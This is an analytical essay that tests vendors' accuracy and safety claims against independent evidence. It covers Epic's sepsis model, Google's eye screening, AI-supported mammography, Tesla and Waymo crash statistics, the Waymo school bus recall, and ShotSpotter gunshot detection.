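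Tuttle and colleagues argue that counting by stay overstates the model's performance. Patients without sepsis stayed for a median of 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for those with it, so they had few opportunities to trigger a false alarm. The other two teams found smaller drops when they evaluated individual scores. Wong and colleagues measured AUCs of 0.75 to 0.86 for sepsis within four hours, and Dutta and colleagues measured 0.84 within eight hours. Local training may explain part of the difference, but Tuttle and colleagues also averaged separate results for each hour of the stay, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

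Many hospitals mute repeat alerts for several hours to reduce interruptions for staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUC fell to 0.53, little better than guessing. They think this happened because early false alarms muted later alerts that came closer to the onset of sepsis. Wong and colleagues found that muting greatly reduced the number of alerts, but most of the remaining ones were still wrong.

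### Google's eye screening in Thailand

Diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness, is easier to define than sepsis because it is visible in a photograph of the retina. Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retina specialists. Nurses there photographed patients' eyes and sent the images to a specialist, and the results could take up to 10 weeks. Google developed an AI system that could return a result in under 10 minutes. MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* reports that the system was more than 90% accurate, which Google's team called "human specialist level".

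Google's researchers had already tested the technology on 25,326 images from Thailand's national screening programme, in *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019). All of these images were clear enough to grade, but clinics produced many that were not.

Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at 11 Thai clinics. The nurses often took photographs in poor light while screening dozens of patients an hour, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. It referred patients with rejected images to a specialist at another clinic on another day, even when the nurse saw no sign of disease. Slow internet caused further delays because the system processed images remotely. One nurse described screening only 10 patients in two hours.

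Even if the accuracy figure is correct, these rejections can greatly increase the number of patients a clinic refers unnecessarily. Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 patients, 900 of whom have no serious eye disease, and the system wrongly refers 4.6% of the healthy patients whose images it can read. If it can read every image, it refers 41 people unnecessarily. If it rejects a fifth of the images and refers those patients too, the number rises to 213.

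Google's own staff conducted the study, and the company changed the procedure in response. Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, explains that eye specialists began to review rejected images alongside the patient's medical records, so the system no longer referred these patients automatically. Even before this change, some nurses found the system very useful, including one who had screened 1,000 patients on her own.

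In a separate study, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022) measured accuracy in the Thai programme, using data from 7,651 patients screened at nine primary care sites between December 2018 and March 2020. The system gave its result on the spot, and regional retina specialists checked each image as a safeguard. A panel of more highly trained specialists then supplied the reference answers for judging both the system and the regional specialists.

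| Sight-threatening retinopathy | AI system | Regional specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94.7% | 93.5% |
| Sensitivity | 91.4% | 84.8% |
| Specificity | 95.4% | 95.5% |
| Positive predictive value | 79.2% | 75.6% |

Google's claim therefore held in ordinary clinics. The system found more of the dangerous cases than the regional specialists, with practically the same specificity. Google and a Bangkok hospital paid for the study. It excluded patients already diagnosed with severe disease and those whose eyes staff couldn't photograph. Nearly a third of the patients still needed a referral because of eye disease, poor vision or ungradable images.

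### AI-supported mammography in Sweden

Accuracy studies can't show whether patients fare better with an AI product than without it. A Swedish trial called MASAI came closer to answering that question for breast screening. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to AI-supported screening. In the AI group, software called Transpara scored each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read each mammogram scored 1 to 9, and two read each one scored 10.

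The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next scheduled screening. These cancers tend to be more aggressive, and some are tumours radiologists missed. The trial tested whether AI-supported reading was non-inferior, meaning that any increase in interval cancers was below a preset limit of 20%.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, reported the final results in January 2026. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88. The 95% interval for the ratio was 0.65 to 1.18, so the AI-supported procedure narrowly passed the test.

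ScreenPoint Medical, which makes Transpara, presented the results of a trial as a 12% reduction in interval cancers, according to Femtech Insider's *ScreenPoint Medical's Breast AI reduced interval cancers by 12% in landmark trial*. There were 82 interval cancers in one group and 93 in the other. The trial doesn't establish a reduction, because these results are compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The company also highlighted 27% fewer aggressive cancers, but that difference, 43 cases against 59, could also be due to chance.

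The evidence that AI support finds more cancers at screening is much stronger. An interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, which *Augmentation or erosion?* summarizes, found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, a difference just short of statistical significance. In the full trial the rates were 6.4 and 5.0, an increase of 29%. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so AI support found more cancers without raising the rate of false alarms. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* adds that radiologists had 44% less reading to do. That reduction depends on the programme normally using two readers.

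It is less clear how much the extra detections helped the women. The detection rates imply that AI support found about 75 more cancers at screening, but the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Standard reading would probably have found some of the others at a later screening, so those women may have benefited from earlier treatment. Others may never have caused harm, and detecting them raises the measured sensitivity even though treatment does the women no good. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, favors the first explanation because most of the additional cancers were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Two years of follow-up is too short to confirm either explanation.

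Swedish regions began to adopt AI-supported mammogram reading when results from a randomized trial were already available. An earlier generation of software, computer-aided detection, also marked suspicious areas on mammograms and came into wide use in breast screening on much weaker evidence. Large studies later found no benefit.

### What the trial, the validations and the audits established

Because MASAI assigned women at random, its researchers can attribute the rise in detection to the AI-supported procedure. The result applies to radiologists working with version 1.7 of the software. Nearly five years passed between the first enrolment and the final results, and ScreenPoint has released newer versions. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared versions 1.7 and 2.1 on mammograms from Norway. Version 2.1 gave the highest risk score to 93.5%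 of cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, but it did no better on interval cancers. The update is therefore unlikely to have made the product much worse, although the comparison doesn't show what radiologists would do with the new scores.

External validation can test a claim at several hospitals without assigning patients to different care, and it can compare two versions on the same patients. For Epic's revised model, it showed that the AUC held up beyond the sites where Epic had measured it. None of the three 2026 studies measured whether the alerts reduced deaths. Validation also didn't produce a threshold that every hospital could use. To catch 60% of cases, Wong and colleagues had to set the alert at a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia.

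A local audit can help a hospital choose its own threshold. In the silent test at Mass General Brigham, at the best-balanced threshold for patients admitted from the emergency department, the model would flag 36% of them and catch 69% of the sepsis cases, and about one alert in five would be right. Managers can weigh that workload before any doctor sees an alert, but another hospital would need to repeat the test.

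Google's eye-screening system has assessed more than 600,000 patients in India. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) checked how well it worked in use, based on a random sample of 4,537 patients. Sensitivity for severe or worse disease was 97.0% and specificity was 96.4%. The system graded the severe cases it missed as moderate disease, so the researchers counted none of the misses as clinically important. The random sample is a major strength, but the team included Google employees, so this was not an independent audit.

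Its findings also apply only to Google's product. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (2025) describes a test of several eye-screening systems for India's public health service. Their sensitivity ranged from 60% to 98%, and their specificity from 14% to 96%.

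## Do self-driving systems crash as rarely as their makers say?

Makers of self-driving systems compare the systems' crash rates with those of human drivers, and the result depends on which crashes, roads and drivers they include. They use this comparison because traffic is never the same twice, so they can't give every system the same test, as a health service can by showing eye-screening systems the same photographs.

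Tesla and Waymo both publish such comparisons, but for very different products. Despite its name, Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a driver-assistance system, so the driver must stay ready to take over. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs robotaxis with nobody at the wheel.

### Tesla's "10 times safer"

In July 2025 Tesla's chief financial officer told investors that a car using FSD was 10 times safer, and the company's chair repeated the figure at a meeting in November. At that meeting, chief executive Elon Musk used a chart to claim 85% fewer crashes, which means about seven times as many miles between crashes.

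Reuters examined Tesla's method in May 2026 with the help of 11 traffic-safety researchers, ten of whom considered the statistics misleading marketing. The largest error was that Tesla compared different kinds of crashes. It counted crashes of its own cars only if an airbag deployed, but for human drivers it used federal figures for all crashes in which a vehicle was towed away, many of which are too mild to set off an airbag.

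To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the average car travels 1 million miles between tow-away crashes and 3 million between airbag crashes. A Tesla that travels 10 million miles between airbag crashes would look 10 times safer than average when compared with the tow-away figure, but only 3.3 times safer when compared with the airbag figure.

The federal data included airbag crashes, so Tesla could have made the fairer comparison. Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician now at the University of Michigan, made it for Reuters and found that Teslas using driver assistance went about three times as far between airbag crashes as the average vehicle. Two other researchers checked his calculation.

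### Why the threefold figure doesn't show that FSD is three times safer

Benedetti warned against reading the corrected figure as a measure of FSD's safety, because Tesla's method has other flaws. One is that it compares Teslas, which are 4.1 years old on average, with all US vehicles, which average 12.8 years. Most carmakers have added automatic emergency braking and blind-spot monitoring in recent years, so a new car of almost any make should crash less often than the national average, even without self-driving software.

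Drivers also choose when to switch FSD on. Tesla's data show that they use it mostly on highways, where crashes per mile are much rarer than on city streets, and research suggests that people often avoid driver assistance in complicated traffic. This can make a system look safer even if it has no effect on crashes. Suppose cars have 0.1 crashes per million miles on highways and 0.5 in cities, whether or not the system is on. If drivers do 80% of their FSD miles on highways but only 40% of their manual miles, the overall rates are 0.18 with FSD and 0.34 without it, which makes FSD seem almost twice as safe.

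The tenfold claim was even more vulnerable to this problem because it included Autopilot, an older and simpler Tesla system meant only for highways. Tesla stopped counting Autopilot in November 2025, when it lowered the claim to sevenfold, but it still compared airbag crashes with tow-away crashes.

Tesla attributes a crash to FSD only if the system was on at some point in the five seconds before impact. NHTSA requires companies to report crashes that happen within 30 seconds of a driver-assistance system switching off. A crash eight seconds after a driver takes over from FSD would therefore appear in NHTSA's count but not in Tesla's. According to *Tesla releases detailed safety report after Waymo co-CEO called for more data*, the company says its window captures crashes in which the driver disengages FSD or the system aborts shortly before impact. Five seconds probably catches most last-moment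 takeovers, and a 30-second window would include some crashes that had nothing to do with FSD. Outsiders can't tell how many crashes fall between the two limits because Tesla keeps its underlying crash data secret.

The figure also measures FSD and a human driver together, just as the Austin record covers robotaxis with their safety monitors. Two former Tesla employees who labeled training videos told Reuters about clips in which FSD failed to recognize pedestrians in crosswalks and drivers took over at the last second. Miles like these count in FSD's favor. Reuters did not see the videos, and the accounts can't show how often such events happen.

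Official figures miss many crashes by human drivers, which makes Tesla look worse by comparison. Tesla points to NHTSA's estimate that people don't report 32% of injury crashes and 60% of crashes with only property damage to the police. Underreporting matters less for crashes severe enough to set off an airbag.

### Tesla's newer figures

Tesla also compares FSD with manually driven Teslas that have features such as automatic emergency braking turned on. It defines a major collision as one in which airbags or other single-use explosive restraints deploy. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* reports the company's February 2026 figures for FSD, which were 830 major collisions in about 4.4 billion miles in the US and Canada.

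| Type of driving | Miles per major collision | Multiple of US average |
|---|---|---|
| US average, as Tesla calculates it | 660,000 | 1 |
| Tesla driven manually, with active safety features | 2.2 million | 3.3 |
| Tesla using FSD | 5.3 million | 8.0 |

With 830 collisions, the 95% interval for FSD's rate extends only about 7% either way, so chance is not a serious problem here, unlike in the Austin robotaxi data. But a Tesla without FSD already goes 3.3 times as far between collisions as the average car, and the mismatch between airbag and tow-away crashes could by itself produce a ratio of that size. FSD might explain the remaining factor of 2.4.

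Tesla's own recent claims are closer to that smaller number. Basenor's *Tesla FSD Now 2x Safer Than Manual Driving Across 12B Miles* reports that in July 2026 the company's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, said FSD goes twice as far between collisions as manual driving. EVANNEX, a blog run by a seller of Tesla accessories, gave figures from the same month of 5.5 million miles per major collision for FSD and 2.2 million for manual driving.

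Tesla did not respond to Reuters' detailed questions. On its website, Tesla acknowledges that its assumptions could make its estimate of the US average too high or too low, but calls the safety benefit of FSD "clear and undeniable". It describes the comparison with manually driven Teslas as the most direct evidence.

That comparison removes most of the difference in vehicle age but not the difference in roads, which produced a factor of 1.9 in the example above without any safety benefit. Tesla's *Article 39*, an online dashboard, deals with this partly by limiting the comparison to highway lane changes, and reports 99% fewer minor collisions with FSD than in manually driven Teslas. But drivers were still supervising, and Tesla itself describes them as highly attentive during these maneuvers.

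Phil Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that nothing useful could be concluded from Tesla's November 2025 figures, and in *New Tesla FSD safety data* he called Tesla's document marketing puffery. This may be too harsh on the comparison between Teslas using supervised FSD and Teslas driven manually, which makes it unlikely that supervised FSD is much more dangerous. But the comparison can't show how much safer FSD is, if at all. Tesla has crash and mileage figures for each type of road, which would help to answer that.

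### Waymo's "95% fewer"

Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It claims that they had 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death (55 fewer) than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Those two figures imply 3 such crashes for Waymo and 58 for human drivers. The table gives the counts implied by this claim and two others.

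| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected for human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% |

Three crashes is a small count, but it is well below the human figure of 58. The exact 95% interval for a count of 3 runs from 0.6 to 8.8, so if the human figure is right, the reduction is probably between 85% and 99%. Missing cases could matter more than chance, because Waymo uses police reports to confirm that an injury was serious and marks the severity as unknown if it can't get the report in time. If three of the unknown cases turned out to be serious, the reduction would fall to 90%.

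The claims for individual cities are weaker. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes for Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about two such crashes over the 8.6 million miles its cars have driven there. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have no such crashes over that distance about 15% of the time.

### How Waymo builds its comparator

Waymo estimates a human crash rate to compare its cars with, using crashes reported to the police and official mileage estimates for the counties where it operates. It includes only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways. It then adjusts the rate for where its cars drive, because dense districts have more crashes per mile. Suppose human drivers have 6 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs. If Waymo does three-quarters of its driving downtown and the rest in the suburbs, its cars should be compared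 with a human rate of 5.

For crashes with any injury, Waymo raises the human drivers' rate to allow for the 32% of crashes that people don't report. Without this adjustment, Waymo's reduction relative to human drivers would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't adjust the human rates for serious injuries or airbag deployments, so those comparisons probably understate its advantage somewhat.

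Waymo also counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed after 100. A robotaxi company counts only its own cars' miles, so it needs the rate per driver. Nationally, there were 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles in 2022, but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Electrek's benchmark of 2 per million miles for the Austin robotaxis looks like a count of crashes, so it probably made Tesla's cars look worse than they should have.

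Some objections to Tesla's method also apply to Waymo. Waymo's cars are newer than average, for example, but this seems to matter little. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, carried out with the insurer Swiss Re, which found 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers overall and 90% fewer than for drivers of recent models.

The human rate also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so the 95% figure doesn't show how Waymo compares with a sober, attentive one. Waymo acknowledges this but says nobody has good data on how many miles such drivers cover. It also can't adjust for time of day, although crashes are generally more frequent late at night.

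Waymo's cars have no human driver who can take over in difficult traffic, as an FSD user can, although the cars can request advice from remote workers. Waymo also publishes the case numbers of the crashes it counts and the mileage behind its rates, so other researchers can repeat the calculation.

Airbag deployments allow a rough comparison of Waymo and Tesla. Waymo's cars deployed their own airbags in about 0.05 crashes per million miles, or roughly one every 20 million miles. Tesla's rate with FSD was one every 5.3 million miles, even though much of that driving was on highways. Tesla also counts deployments of other restraints, such as seat-belt tensioners, which may fire in milder crashes, and different cars trigger airbags at different thresholds. Still, these differences would have to be very large to explain a fourfold gap.

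### What independent researchers found

IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion miles by human drivers in the same places. After removing reports too minor to compare, IIHS counted 64 driverless Waymo crashes that a person would probably have reported to the police, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers had. The injury crash rate was 81% lower, close to Waymo's own figure of 82%.

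The reduction in police-reportable crashes varied greatly between cities. IIHS did not report injury crashes by city, so the table shows its results for all police-reportable crashes next to Waymo's results for injury crashes.

| City | Waymo: crashes with any injury, through June 2026 | IIHS: all police-reportable crashes, 2021–24 |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 71% fewer | 76% fewer |
| San Francisco | 90% fewer | 35% fewer |
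| Los Angeles | 65% fewer | 71% fewer |
| Austin | 84% fewer | 4% more |

The Austin result comes from a small sample. San Francisco is harder to explain, because it is the best of the four cities in one column and one of the worst in the other. The periods differ, and Waymo may prevent injuries there much more effectively than it prevents minor crashes. The human rates could also be responsible. In San Francisco, Waymo's cars have 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with its estimate of 6.71 for human drivers. In Phoenix, the figures are 0.56 and 1.95. If San Francisco drivers report an unusually small share of minor crashes, the human rate in the IIHS comparison would be too low. Waymo notes that reporting may vary between places, but neither set of figures can confirm this explanation. If San Francisco's human rate were as low as Phoenix's, Waymo's cars there would still have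 had about 66% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

The IIHS results also depend on its researchers' judgment of which crashes people would report. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used an AI model to apply a similar standard to the written reports and kept 26.8% of them as definitely or possibly reportable, compared with about 22% at IIHS. If the same difference applied to Waymo, its count would rise from 64 crashes to about 79, and the reduction would fall from 68% to about 60%. The conclusion would still hold, but IIHS relied on Waymo for the mileage and the crash reports.

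Jang's main analysis compares the types of crash that driverless cars and human drivers have. This requires no mileage data, so Jang could include every company that files reports with NHTSA. Of 2,450 incidents, 828 occurred from 2021 to 2024, the years for which a national sample of human crashes was available. Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path made up a much smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones (0.23 to 0.46 times as large). For single-vehicle crashes, the ratio was 0.19 to 0.56.

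These shares can't show whether driverless cars crash less often, because a fleet could have an unusual mix of crashes and still have too many. But Waymo's claimed reductions follow the same pattern. By its count, injury crashes between vehicles at intersections fell by 96% and single-vehicle ones by 97%, while rear-end crashes fell by 48%. If Waymo had failed to report crashes at random, its total would fall but the mix would stay the same.

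Nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes are rear-end crashes, and other drivers appear to cause most of them. In the more serious rear-end crashes that Jang examined, driverless cars hit the vehicle in front about once for every eight times that another vehicle hit them from behind. Human drivers as a group hit the vehicle in front as often as they are hit from behind. Sudden braking could make a car more likely to be hit, although Jang found no sign that driverless cars were stationary unusually often in these crashes.

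Jang's study uses an AI model to code crash types, which is a weakness because the model was correct only 74% of the time. The single-vehicle result is still well supported, because the model tended to put too many crashes in that category and correcting the error makes the difference larger. The result for turning crashes is less certain, because the structured data provide no direct check on how well the model identified them.

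Towing complicates this comparison, as it does Tesla's. In 791 of the crashes, only the driverless car was towed, while in 159 the other vehicle was. Driverless cars are usually the ones hit, so damage alone doesn't explain the difference. Companies often tow a car that can't resume driving itself, even if a human could have driven it away.

Many robotaxis are also empty when they crash, which leaves fewer people to hurt. Jang found that 52% of driverless crashes involved a car with no passengers. Among the more serious crashes, 28% of driverless ones caused an injury, compared with 66% of human-driven ones. When Jang counted only driverless cars with passengers, the injury rate rose to 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the difference. That figure is only an estimate, because occupied cars may follow different routes at different times.

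Jang's shares, applied to Waymo's injury count, give a rough estimate of the effect of empty cars. If their crashes had caused injuries as often as those of occupied cars, Waymo would have had roughly 285 injury crashes instead of 183, and the reduction would be about 72%. The estimate is rough because the two datasets cover different crashes. Waymo's 82% reduction in airbag crashes is better evidence that empty seats don't explain most of its advantage, because its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside.

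### Can Waymo show that it prevents deaths?

Waymo accepts that it hasn't driven enough to compare death rates, and it doesn't publish deaths separately. If none of its three serious crashes was fatal, its 271.3 million miles are just enough to show, by the rule of three, a death rate below the national rate for 2023, but not quite enough for 2025. With one death, they wouldn't be enough for either year. The comparison is also rough because the national rates include freeways and rural roads.

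Waymo also cites a simulation based on fatal human crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Waymo's software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The result suggests the software could prevent many deaths caused by human error, but it can't rule out fatal mistakes that human drivers don't make.

### The school bus recall

Crash counts also leave out dangerous driving that doesn't end in a crash. In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus with its stop signals on, because children may be crossing the road. NHTSA began investigating Waymo in October 2025 after a video from Atlanta showed one of its cars going around a stopped bus while children were getting off.

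Waymo described the cause in a December filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo's software includes features to keep its cars from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated August 20, 2025, changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior. As a result, the software sometimes treated a Waymo car waiting for a school bus as an obstruction and drove it on while the bus's signals were still active.

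Waymo found the first known case through its monitoring on September 22. The company installed a fix between November 5 and November 17, then recalled the software on 3,067 vehicles in December. It knew of 12 police citations related to the fault and no collisions. Even if a fault like this eventually caused a few crashes, Waymo's crash statistics would show very little about it because they combine every software version since the service began.

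By late November, the Austin school district had documented 19 illegal passes of school buses and asked Waymo to stop operating while students traveled to and from school. The head of NHTSA's defects office emailed Waymo to ask whether it would do so (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo declined and said its fixes were sufficient, according to *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (Axios, 2025). The district's count had reached 24 by mid-January, according to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026).

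At least one of the later cases had a different cause. The U.S. National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an empty Waymo car that stopped for a school bus in Austin on January 12. The car sent a remote worker in Michigan a question about whether the bus's signals were active. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles passed the same bus, so human drivers may well do this often too. Waymo considered how often they do before deciding on the recall, but its filing doesn't give the rate.

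### Did the fix work?

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall solved the problem, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. NHTSA said that most of the school bus incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the software fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the total number of incidents is confidential.

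The fix may have helped even though most of the incidents came after it. The faulty software was in wide use for only about two months, and almost a year has passed since. If there were 20 incidents in the two months before the fix and 40 in the ten months after it, two-thirds would have come after the fix, but the monthly number would have fallen from 10 to 4. Growth in Waymo's driving would make the improvement per mile even larger. NHTSA's statement does show that Waymo's cars kept passing school buses, whether because the update was incomplete or because of other failures, such as the remote worker's mistake.

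Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) also reports the claim about citations. That claim may be true, but citations are an incomplete record of illegal passes. The first known case in the recall report didn't lead to a citation. Education Week (2026) reports that Austin's cases were found through cameras on its buses, and a district without such cameras could easily miss them. The period since March also includes the school summer holidays.

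Other failures can endanger people without causing a crash. Former Tesla employees told Reuters that they regularly saw FSD fail to pull over for emergency vehicles, and a car that blocks an ambulance may harm a patient. Waymo's recall shows that preventing one such failure can cause another, since its cars passed school buses because of features meant to stop them from getting in the way. In June 2026, Waymo separately recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after several had driven past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*).

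A proper test of the school bus fix would compare the number of illegal passes per stopped bus that Waymo's cars met before and after the update. Waymo's sensors probably recorded both the passes and the buses. Cameras on school buses could help researchers estimate a similar rate for human drivers, because they also record other vehicles that pass, such as the five on January 12.

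## Do police detection tools find what their sellers say they find?

Austin's school district used the cameras on its buses as a second record, but police can rarely check a detection tool that way. An officer who answers a gunshot alert and finds an empty street usually can't tell whether the tool was wrong or the shooter had left. Sellers of these tools publish very high accuracy figures, some of which count only the errors that police can prove and report.

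### How ShotSpotter's 97% is calculated

SoundThinking, a California company formerly called ShotSpotter, sells a gunshot detection system named ShotSpotter. Microphones around a neighborhood pick up loud bangs. Software estimates where each bang came from and discards sounds that clearly aren't gunfire. An employee then listens to the recording, looks at the waveform, and either alerts the police or dismisses the sound. The process should take less than 60 seconds.

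ShotSpotter claimed 97% accuracy across all its customers over two years, including a false positive rate of 0.5%. It said the figures came directly from police departments' reports to the company and that Edgeworth Analytics, a data firm, had confirmed them. ShotSpotter commissioned that check. Edgeworth Analytics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy* (2022) analyzed 672,496 alerts from 2019 to 2021 and put accuracy at 97.69%. Customers had identified 0.36% of the alerts as false.

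"False positive rate" normally means the share of non-cases that a detector flags, but here it means the share of alerts that were wrong. A rate of 0.5% therefore means a positive predictive value of 99.5%.

The accuracy figure covers four kinds of error: an alert without gunfire, gunfire that the system wrongly dismissed, gunfire it never detected, and a location more than 25 meters off. ShotSpotter counts an error only if a customer reports it and the company agrees after a review. According to a University of Michigan summary (2022), an alert counts as false only if police go to the location, find proof that the sound was something else, such as fireworks, and tell the company. If they find no evidence either way, ShotSpotter doesn't count the alert as false.

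Because customers might not report every error, Edgeworth recalculated accuracy without the customers that reported the fewest potential errors, removing first the bottom 5% and then the bottom 10%. Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. But this test only compares customers with one another, so it can't detect errors that all of them fail to report. Suppose 20 cities each receive 1,000 alerts, of which 400 are false. Eighteen cities prove and report five false alerts each, and two report none. The measured false positive rate is 0.45% with all 20 cities and 0.5% without the two that reported none, while the true rate is 40%. The seller also commissioned a later audit, Edgeworth Economics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy, 2019-2022*, which again relied on customers to report errors.

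### What New York's auditors found

For the 2024 *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight*, the New York City Comptroller's auditors used the police department's log of what officers found after each alert. The department counts an alert as a confirmed shooting if there is physical evidence, video, a victim, an eyewitness, an arrest or a 911 call reporting a shooting. In the eight months the auditors sampled from 2022 and 2023, police confirmed between 8% and 20% of alerts.

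The table gives the breakdown for June 2023, with the way ShotSpotter's method would treat each group.

| Police finding | Alerts | Share | Under ShotSpotter's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed shooting | 122 | 13% | Correct |
| Unfounded, such as firecrackers | 47 | 5% | False, if police report it and the company agrees |
| Unconfirmed | 771 | 82% | Correct |

Between 13% and 95% of that month's alerts could have been correct, depending on how many of the 771 unconfirmed alerts were gunfire. Even 95% is below the company's claim, since a false positive rate of 0.5% would have produced about 5 false alerts in New York, and officers recorded 47. June may be an unusually bad month because people set off fireworks in the weeks before Independence Day, and officers may have labeled some real gunfire as unfounded. But it would take a lot of mislabeling to explain a tenfold difference.

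ShotSpotter replied that the audit focused on the wrong metrics, according to Smart Cities Dive. The police department also objected, arguing that the log records only what officers find at the scene and that later evidence may confirm more shootings. The department doesn't track how often this happens.

### Does finding no evidence mean no shot?

An alert can be correct even if officers find no evidence of a shooting. A shooter can leave before the police arrive, a revolver leaves no casings on the ground, and casings are hard to find in the dark. The share of alerts that were correct therefore depends on how often officers find evidence at real shootings. If they find it half the time, the 13% confirmation rate means that about 26% of June's alerts were correct. If they find it a quarter of the time, the share rises to about 52%. For 95% to be correct, officers would have to find nothing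 at 86% of real shootings.

Edgeworth's 2022 audit cites a Brookings Institution estimate, based on ShotSpotter data, that 88% of gunfire incidents go unreported to the police. The estimate might make such a low rate seem plausible, but it will be too high if many of ShotSpotter's alerts are false. In New York, 27% of the shootings confirmed in June 2023 had no matching 911 call. The share is probably higher for gunfire in general, because a 911 call is one way to confirm a shooting.

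Better data could settle the question. Police could take shootings caught on video and check how often officers found any other evidence, which would give the missing percentage. Outside experts could also classify a random sample of alert recordings, mixed with recordings of known gunfire and known fireworks, without knowing which was which. Firing guns at known times and places would test whether the system detects real shots, but it wouldn't give the share of alerts that are false, because that also depends on how many fireworks and backfiring cars a neighborhood has. SoundThinking's *Response to Campaign Zero Claims* (2024) rejects the accusation that the company has never published results from validation testing.

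A 2021 MacArthur Justice Center study found that police recorded no gun-related crime after 89% of ShotSpotter alerts in Chicago, and no crime of any kind after 86%, according to a summary from the University of Michigan (2026). The remaining 11% is close to New York's figure and has the same weakness, because an alert that leads to no police report may still have been gunfire. SoundThinking lists the study among the criticisms it disputes.

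### A contract that rewards false alarms

New York's contract requires ShotSpotter to detect 90% of outdoor gunfire in the areas it covers. The city calculates the score this way:

score = alerts sent ÷ (alerts sent + shootings missed + shootings wrongly dismissed)

A proper measure of sensitivity would count only real shootings, but this formula treats every alert as a shooting, so false alarms raise the score. In Manhattan in February 2022, ShotSpotter sent 105 alerts and missed or dismissed 30 shootings, which gave it a score of 78%. Another 165 false alerts would have raised the score to 90%.

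By June 2023 the score was above 90% in every borough. ShotSpotter sent 940 alerts that month, so it could have missed as many as 104 shootings and still met the target across the city. With that many misses, it would have found only 122 of 226 confirmed shootings, or 54%. The contract score can also be low when the confirmation rate is high. The auditors chose July 2022 because it had the lowest contract score of the year, but it had the highest confirmation rate of the eight months.

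SoundThinking owes the city a credit worth two weeks of a borough's fees if ShotSpotter misses the target there in at least two months of a quarter. It owes nothing for false alerts, and the comptroller thinks this gives it a significant incentive to send too many alerts. In its 2024 response, the company said it was "absolutely false" that it has no contractual liability for false alerts. It may have such liability under its contracts with other cities.

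The police department also argues that ShotSpotter speeds up its response. The auditors found that officers reached the scene 1 minute 38 seconds faster after an alert than after a 911 call about outdoor gunfire. Public data had suggested a five-minute advantage. The real advantage is probably somewhat larger than the auditors' figure, because people take time to call 911. But officers also spent about 427 hours in June 2023 on alerts that they couldn't confirm or that proved unfounded.

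The auditors advised the city not to renew the contract without a fuller evaluation, and the police department disagreed. The New York City Comptroller's *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal* reports that the office later refused to register an extension, on the ground that the extension broke the city's procurement rules.

### Can Flock be 96% right and 71% wrong?

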